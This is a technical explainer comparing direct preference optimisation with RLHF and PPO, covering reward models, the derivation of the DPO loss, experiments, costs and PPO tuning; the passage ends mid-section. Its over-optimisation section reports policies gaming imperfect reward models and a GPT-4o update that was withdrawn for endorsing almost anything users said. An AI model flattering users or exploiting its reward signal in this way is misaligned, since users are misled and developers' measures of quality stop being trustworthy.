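# Direct preference optimisation compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback: over-fitting, instability and performance

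## How language models are trained on human preferences

In preference training, developers teach a language model which answers people prefer. The classical method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a scoring network to human judgements, then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a scoring network or trial and error. By 2024 DPO dominated the training of open models, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF. Training recipes have since added further stages, many of which use rewards that a program can check. Researchers have disagreed since DPO appeared about whether it produces models as good as those trained with RLHF.

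### The probability of an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its adjustable weights, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a *policy*, and the literature uses this term for the language model in training.

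These products become tiny very quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to hold. Its natural logarithm is a manageable −139. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum over tokens, and they turn the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer into a simple difference. That difference appears in nearly every formula below. (One side effect is that long answers have lower log-probabilities than short ones just because they are long.)

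### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The usual notation is $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser.

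Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Their method comes largely from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so even careful labelling leaves a lot of disagreement in the data.

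Contractors supply only some of the preference labels, and according to Lambert, AI models now supply much of the feedback. Some companies also show users of their products two answers side by side and record which one they choose. Programs can build pairs too. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a reply entirely in lowercase. The developer samples one answer with that instruction and one without it, and marks the first as preferred. Annotators often grade how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but almost everyone reduces the grade to preferred and rejected before training, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

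### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Classical RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training minimises a loss, the negative log-probability of the tokens in those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, some from customers and some from their contractors. Preference training then starts from the SFT model. A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy (the model being trained) has moved.

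The next step turns comparisons into scores. It rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Each answer has an underlying reward $r(x, y)$, a single number, and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l), \qquad \Pr(y_w \text{ is preferred to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

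Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Rewards of 101 and 100 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model a useful approximation. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of single numbers can reproduce their choices.

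The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

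where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. This is an ordinary classification loss. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 1, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss; if it puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, the pair contributes 1.31. The contribution shrinks as the correct gap widens but never quite reaches zero. Meta's Llama 2 used a variant that demanded wider gaps for strongly preferred pairs, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

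To test how well reward models predict labellers' choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6%. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

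### The objective and the PPO loop

With a reward model in hand, developers look for a policy that earns high rewards without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, it is the policy's log-probability for an answer minus the reference model's, averaged over answers the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ (which Liu and colleagues write as $\tau$) sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to where it started. If an answer has a log-probability of −130 under the policy and −139 under the reference model, the policy is about 8,100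 times as likely to generate it. With a reward of 3 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ and the net reward is 2.1.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable as the policy drifts away from those answers. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. DPO starts from the same objective but solves it with algebra instead of reinforcement learning.

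The reason for using reinforcement learning at all is that an answer consists of discrete tokens. Developers cannot pass a gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) from the reward back through the act of choosing words. They have to sample answers, score them and make the better ones more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps four networks in play:

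| Network | What it does | Does it change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the log-probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Value model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

In each iteration, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, which need no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. The *advantage*, $A_t$, is the difference between the reward an answer received and the value model's prediction, which serves as a baseline. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. After a few such updates, the policy generates new answers for the next iteration.

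Because each batch is a small random sample, the updates are noisy, and one oversized step can do real damage. PPO limits the step. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook, it compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Calling that ratio $\rho_t$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

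If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a batch stops raising the probability of a token that turned out well once that probability has gone from 0.10 to above 0.12. A later algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

InstructGPT was trained with the full method. Labellers preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time.

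### Over-fitting, over-optimisation and instability

Papers on preference training report three kinds of failure that are easy to confuse, partly because all of them can lead to bad answers.

Over-fitting means that a model has learned quirks of its training data that make it worse on new prompts. Researchers check for it by measuring performance on data held back from training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each answer appeared in several pairs, and their reward model over-fitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update prevented this. A rising loss on held-out data is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the answers have become worse. The held-out loss of their SFT models began to rise after one pass, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, so the team trained for 16.

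Over-optimisation occurs because the reward model is an imperfect measure of quality. The policy keeps getting better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, while the quality of its responses rises at first and then declines. Testing on held-out prompts reveals this decline only if an independent judge scores the responses. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

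Such a run can look healthy, as an update to GPT-4o showed. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it to the previous version. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model was endorsing almost anything users told it. Training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* that this signal had overpowered the main rewards. The KL penalty is the main defence against this sort of decline, but it only slows the drift and can't repair a faulty reward.

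Training is unstable when a run collapses, diverges, or gives very different results after small changes of settings. Ouyang and colleagues found that training reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used 6-billion-parameter models instead. Clipping in PPO is also meant to reduce instability. An unstable run can fail before it over-fits, but over-optimisation can also occur when training is stable.

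A reward model that has over-fitted its preference pairs will overrate certain answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards those answers. Direct methods can also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

### Offline and on-policy data

Offline data are fixed before training begins. On-policy data are answers that the model generates during training, so they reflect its current behaviour, including its mistakes. In classical RLHF, PPO learns from on-policy answers, but the reward model that scores them is usually trained on earlier judgements of a fixed set of answer pairs. For InstructGPT, most of those pairs came from the earlier SFT models.

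Basic DPO trains only on a fixed set of answer pairs. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, so the data are typical of the model at the start. Developers often reuse public datasets whose answers came from other models. Rafailov and colleagues then advise fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, to narrow the mismatch. The term "offline" therefore covers both data that fit the model closely and data that hardly fit it. Iterative DPO is a compromise in which the latest model writes new answers, people or an AI judge label them, and another round of DPO follows.

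### What "reward-free" means

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, divide the field into reward-based methods such as PPO and reward-free methods such as DPO. The second label is easy to misread. DPO does without a separate reward model, but it still defines a reward, which anyone can calculate from the policy and the reference model:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

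This is the *implicit reward*. For the answer with log-probabilities of −130 and −139, and $\beta$ at 0.1, it is 0.9. If the rejected answer to the same prompt has a log-probability of −121 under the policy and −120 under the reference model, its implicit reward is −0.1. The difference between the two rewards is the *margin*. Here it is 1.0, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into the same 73% probability as before. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this margin in place of the gap between two scores.

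## The case for training directly on preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution. For any reward and reference model, a formula gives the exact best policy. Rearranged, it gives the reward for which a given policy is best. Developers can therefore rewrite the reward-model loss in terms of the policy and minimise it directly, and the network they train is the finished language model. On this view, PPO uses a lot of computation to approximate a solution that algebra provides.

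### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, with any reward $r$. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can also move inside the logarithm, as a factor that multiplies the reference model's probability. With $u(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for that product, the problem becomes

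$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{u(x,y)} \right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and $u$. The trouble is that $u$ doesn't sum to 1 over all possible answers, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{u(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y u(x,y)$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. (Researchers in reinforcement learning knew this result well before DPO.)

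The formula reweights the reference model's answers according to their rewards. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The best policy gives B 40% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 65% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 99.98% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ answers of 200 tokens. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

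$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the two-answer example with $\beta$ at 1, $\log Z(x)$ is 0.295, and the implicit rewards are −0.295 for A and 0.705 for B. Both are too low by 0.295, but they still differ by exactly 1. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $\hat r^*$ for the implicit reward of $\pi^*$, the predicted preference is

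$$\Pr(y_w \text{ is preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(\hat r^*(x,y_w) - \hat r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and asks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

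Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $m_\theta$ is the margin. Apart from $\beta$, the loss depends only on the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two answers.

The loss takes about four lines of code, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 6*. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry.

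### One pair, and the gradient

Take a single preference pair some way into training, with $\beta$ at 0.1:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −38 | −45 |
| Difference | 2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (difference times 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or 0.47. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69.

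This modest improvement required a large change in the policy. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is now $e^5$, or about 150, times what it was under the reference model. To reach a margin of 1 and a predicted probability of 73%, that factor would have to grow to about 22,000. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the present shift would already give a margin of 2.5 and a probability of 92%. In DPO, a larger $\beta$ therefore lets the policy fit the preference data with less change from the reference model.

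The gradient shows what each pair contributes to an update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit reward. It starts at 0.5. For the pair above it is 0.38, and it would be 0.62 if the policy ranked the two answers in the wrong order by the same margin. It falls to 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs lose influence as the policy learns to rank them correctly.

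Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters a good deal. They tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation, it produced a model that repeated the word "when" line after line. They blamed the downward pressure on rejected answers, which never weakens in this baseline.

### The general form

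The substitution doesn't depend on the logistic function. A developer could train a reward model with some other classification loss, and could put the DPO margin into that loss just as well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the whole family as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(m_\theta)\right]$$

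where $m_\theta$ is the margin and $g$ is a convex function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, add the condition that $g$ slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by widening the margin in the right direction. Besides DPO, the best-known members are identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF):

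| Method | $g(m)$ | Loss at margin 0.5 | Loss at margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 4 |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\, 1-m)$ | 0.50 | 0 |

The loss values are not comparable between rows, but their slopes show how each method changes the margin. DPO always pushes for a wider margin, but more weakly as the margin grows. SLiC-HF stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO pushes the margin towards 1 from either side, which is meant to keep the policy from becoming extreme when preferences are one-sided.

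The original IPO loss, as set out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), has a squared term that compares the gap between the two log-ratios with a target of $1/(2\tau)$. Setting $\beta = 2\tau$ gives the version in the table, up to a constant factor. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gap is 10. The pair worked out above has a gap of 5, so IPO would keep widening it.

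SLiC-HF fits the family more loosely. In *SLiC-HF* (2023), Zhao, Joshi and colleagues minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The loss used by Zhao and colleagues has no reference model. Its second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the policy near its starting point by training it to keep imitating a target answer. They set $\delta$ to 1. In the worked pair, the reference model already favours the preferred answer by 2, so their ranking term would be zero from the start. The version in the table would start with a loss of 1, because it counts only the change since training began.

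Some contemporaries of DPO drop reinforcement learning but are not direct methods in this sense. RRHF, for example, uses a reward model to rank several answers and then trains the policy to reproduce the ranking (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

The choice of $g$ seems to matter less than the choice of $\beta$. Tang and colleagues added three more functions from the older literature on classification and compared all six on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. All six reached similar peaks, but the squared loss and a one-sided variant of it peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. Comparing methods at a single $\beta$ can therefore easily favour the wrong one.

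### What the equivalence theorem covers

DPO expresses every reward as a log-ratio between two language models. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this does not restrict the rewards a model can learn. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the shift cancels between two responses to the same prompt. They also have the same best policy, because the shift changes only $Z(x)$.

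The theorem states that if $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward gives another reward in the same class, because this term depends only on the prompt. By the inversion formula, the result is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. No other reward in the class has this form, because adding a nonzero term that depends only on the prompt would multiply every answer's probability by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

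If one team fits a reward model perfectly to a set of preferences and finds the optimal policy for it, and another team minimises the DPO loss perfectly on the same preferences, both arrive at the same policy. Tang and colleagues extended this result to the general form, matching each direct loss to a reward model trained on the same $g$. They did not need to assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the choices don't follow it, both teams' models misfit them in the same way.

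The word "perfectly" carries a lot of weight. The result concerns global minima, and the derivation lets the policy be any distribution at all, whereas a real training run stops somewhere short of the minimum with a network of limited capacity. Tang and colleagues looked at what the loss does on the way there. Near the start of training, when margins are small, they approximate it by the first terms of a series. For DPO these are

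$$g(m) \approx 0.693 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

At the worked pair's margin of 0.5, this gives 0.474, which matches the exact loss to three decimal places. The middle term moves the policy towards the preferred answer. The last term penalises large departures from the reference model, like the KL penalty in RLHF, but it measures them on the answers in the dataset rather than on those the policy currently generates.

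Both penalties are smallest when the policy matches the reference model, but reducing one doesn't always reduce the other, as Tang and colleagues showed with a small mathematical example. In their summarisation runs, the two penalties moved together as long as the policy stayed close to the reference model, but less closely when a small $\beta$ let it move further away. The equivalence is therefore exact at the optimum but only approximate during training, and experiments are needed to determine how much that matters in practice.

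### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues ran their cleanest test on film reviews. They gave GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model, the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review, and the model had to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced the human judge. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They therefore knew the true reward behind every label, which is unknown when humans judge.

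They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler baselines, mostly varying how tightly the policy was held to the reference model. Every 100 steps they measured the true reward and the KL divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, even compared with a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's.

In that last comparison, PPO used the true reward, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation. This supports skipping the reinforcement learning loop, but it also means that these PPO runs fell short of what their own objective allowed. Better-tuned runs might have closed some of the gap.

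Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on a more realistic task, summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's 57%. PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were steadier. The researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$, so DPO may have done better with more tuning.

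Human raters also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, choosing them in 58% of 272 judgements. The raters were volunteers, mostly Stanford students or recent graduates in technical subjects, and two people judging the same pair of summaries agreed only 65% of the time. If the judgements are treated as independent, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so DPO's lead is probably real but could be small. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time when asked which summary was better, and 54% of the time when the question also asked for concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it produced choices closer to human judgements.

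They also tested the two summarisers, without further training, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries in 36% of cases and PPO's in 26%. This gap is larger than on Reddit, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. However, this is only one test of transfer, from one kind of summarisation to another, and both systems lost to the reference summaries most of the time.

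The dialogue experiment is the weakest support for DPO over PPO, because it has no usable PPO result. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. They tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base Pythia model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used best-of-128 sampling, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks one. DPO matched or beat this with a tiny fraction of the computation per answer, and was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own preferred answers.

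The preferred answers in the dataset were not always correct. For the sum 7 plus 2, the preferred answer was 11, which GPT-4 wrongly judged to be accurate. The DPO model answered nine but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method".

SLiC-HF, which appeared in the same month as DPO, also supports training directly on preference pairs, with a similar qualification. Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on people's comparisons of other models' summaries. After this training, a separate ranking model ranked its summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time, up from 45%. However, the summaries grew longer as training continued, and Zhao and colleagues used the same ranking model to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

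Human raters chose the much smaller SLiC-HF model over OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO summariser 66% of the time. But that model came from another version of the method, which uses a learned ranking model to pick winners among fresh samples. Because this version still depends on a ranking model, the result is evidence only that developers can do without PPO.

These experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters on short, single-turn tasks, apart from one 11-billion-parameter SLiC-HF summariser that Zhao and colleagues did not compare with PPO. For models of this size and tasks of this kind, the experiments are good evidence that DPO was at least as effective as the PPO implementations then available to academic researchers.

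### What direct training saves

The case from cost is easier to establish. The PPO figures here come from Zhao and colleagues' account of OpenAI's summariser, which had four networks of the same size:

| | PPO | DPO | SLiC-HF (direct version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during training | 4 | 2, or 1 with stored reference values | 1 |
| Models that training updates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers generated during training | About 1 million | None | None |

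DPO can train with only one model in memory because the reference model never changes. A developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and store them, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by about half. Someone still has to generate and label the answers in the preference pairs, but PPO also needs those pairs to train its reward model.

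The larger saving comes from not having to generate answers during training. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but in training it can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. PPO also has to finish each update before generating the next batch. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, identify this sequential generation as the step that takes most of the time in reinforcement learning on language models. DPO's memory advantage has shrunk, because GRPO drops the value model and needs no reward model where a program can check the answers.

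*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) recorded the energy used in each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating answers for reinforcement learning used 87% of the energy of the stages after supervised fine-tuning. Those answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the processors that update the model were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for them. For the instruction-following version, reinforcement learning used about 4,300 of 5,700 kilowatt-hours, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO used the rest.

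DPO also took less time than reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3* (2025). Testing a full range of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 processors for each setting. The first reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 processors.

Two other findings by Morrison and colleagues qualify the saving. DPO's final runs used little computing, but the team tried so many variants first that development took up 97% of all the computing used for DPO. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which needed more computing, improved on the DPO models by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction-following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning.

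### What DPO's users report

Low cost mattered most to people outside the large companies. Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had only received supervised fine-tuning. Researchers didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until that autumn. The models that followed, such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, made the field accessible to many more researchers.

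The best evidence from a large developer comes from Meta, which trained Llama 3 using DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-J. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained mainly on its newest preference data, collected with the best models from the previous round. DPO therefore worked at this scale, but the responses in Meta's data were close to what the model being trained would produce, so a team reusing an old public dataset shouldn't count on the same result.

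More recent models tend to be trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the most direct way to instil the desired behaviour, but an expensive one. The model's developers use DPO beforehand to teach things like output format and the model's identity at much lower cost. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model goes through reinforcement learning first, then DPO on a fixed dataset, and then online DPO, in which the model writes new answers as it trains. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) credits the fixed-dataset stage with improvements "across the board".

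Lambert describes DPO today as a way to get a good model, but not the best one. He suspects that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that could produce better models.

Online DPO saves less computation than offline DPO because it needs fresh answers and something to judge them. For the smaller Apertus model, eight of the 24 machines in the online stage were used only to judge answers. Mistral, a French company, also finishes training its Ministral 3 reasoning models with online DPO, after reinforcement learning. A reward model scores the answers in that stage, according to *Ministral 3* (2026).

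## The case for keeping a reward model and reinforcement learning

By early 2024, models trained with DPO did well on academic benchmarks, while the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. Xu and colleagues investigated why, and concluded that PPO had done poorly in academic work because of poor settings, and that well-tuned PPO beats DPO in dialogue and, by a wider margin, in programming.

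### What the policy learns from its own answers

If the policy starts to give high probability to an answer that is in none of the preference pairs, the DPO loss does not penalise it. Under PPO, such an answer soon appears in the policy's samples, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty restrains the policy. PPO can also learn from unlabelled prompts, which cost far less to collect than preference pairs.

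Xu and colleagues prove part of this argument. Any policy that PPO reaches by fully optimising a well-fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, so the same flaws in the data can affect DPO. The converse does not hold, because in a counterexample with three answers, DPO can move most of the probability to an answer missing from the data. But that half of the proof needs an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, and real language models give every answer some probability. The equivalence theorem of Rafailov and colleagues then applies, and every policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the data equally well. The practical difference therefore depends on which of these many solutions each method finds.

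Xu and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts, eight possible answers and preference data that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probability low and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty. Because the toy problem is so small, the case for keeping a reward model and reinforcement learning depends mostly on their experiments with language models.

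### Making PPO work

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" started from DeepSpeed-Chat, a public implementation of PPO, with 64 answers in a batch, and improved it in three steps. The main test was APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with tests that check whether a program works. The policy was a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The paper also applied the same steps to dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and scored the replies with a reward model not used in training.

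| Version (each PPO row adds one change) | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| With large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

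The APPS columns give the share of problems the model solved with at least one of five programs. Baseline PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model on introductory problems, and a researcher who tested only that baseline would have concluded that PPO doesn't work for code.

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch. With $\mu$ for their mean and $s$ for their standard deviation, PPO uses

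$$\hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu}{s}$$

If one program in ten passes and the value model predicts a reward of 1 for all of them, the advantages are 9 for the program that passed and −1 for the others. Normalisation turns these into 3 and −0.33, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards. Normalising the advantages was enough on its own to bring PPO back to about the level of the SFT model.

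Larger batches of 512 answers make each update less noisy, which probably matters most when success is rare. The SFT model solved 3.9% of competition problems in five attempts, so between 0.8% and 3.9% of its individual programs were correct. On average, 64 such programs would include 0.5 to 2.5 correct ones, and 512 would include 4 to 20.

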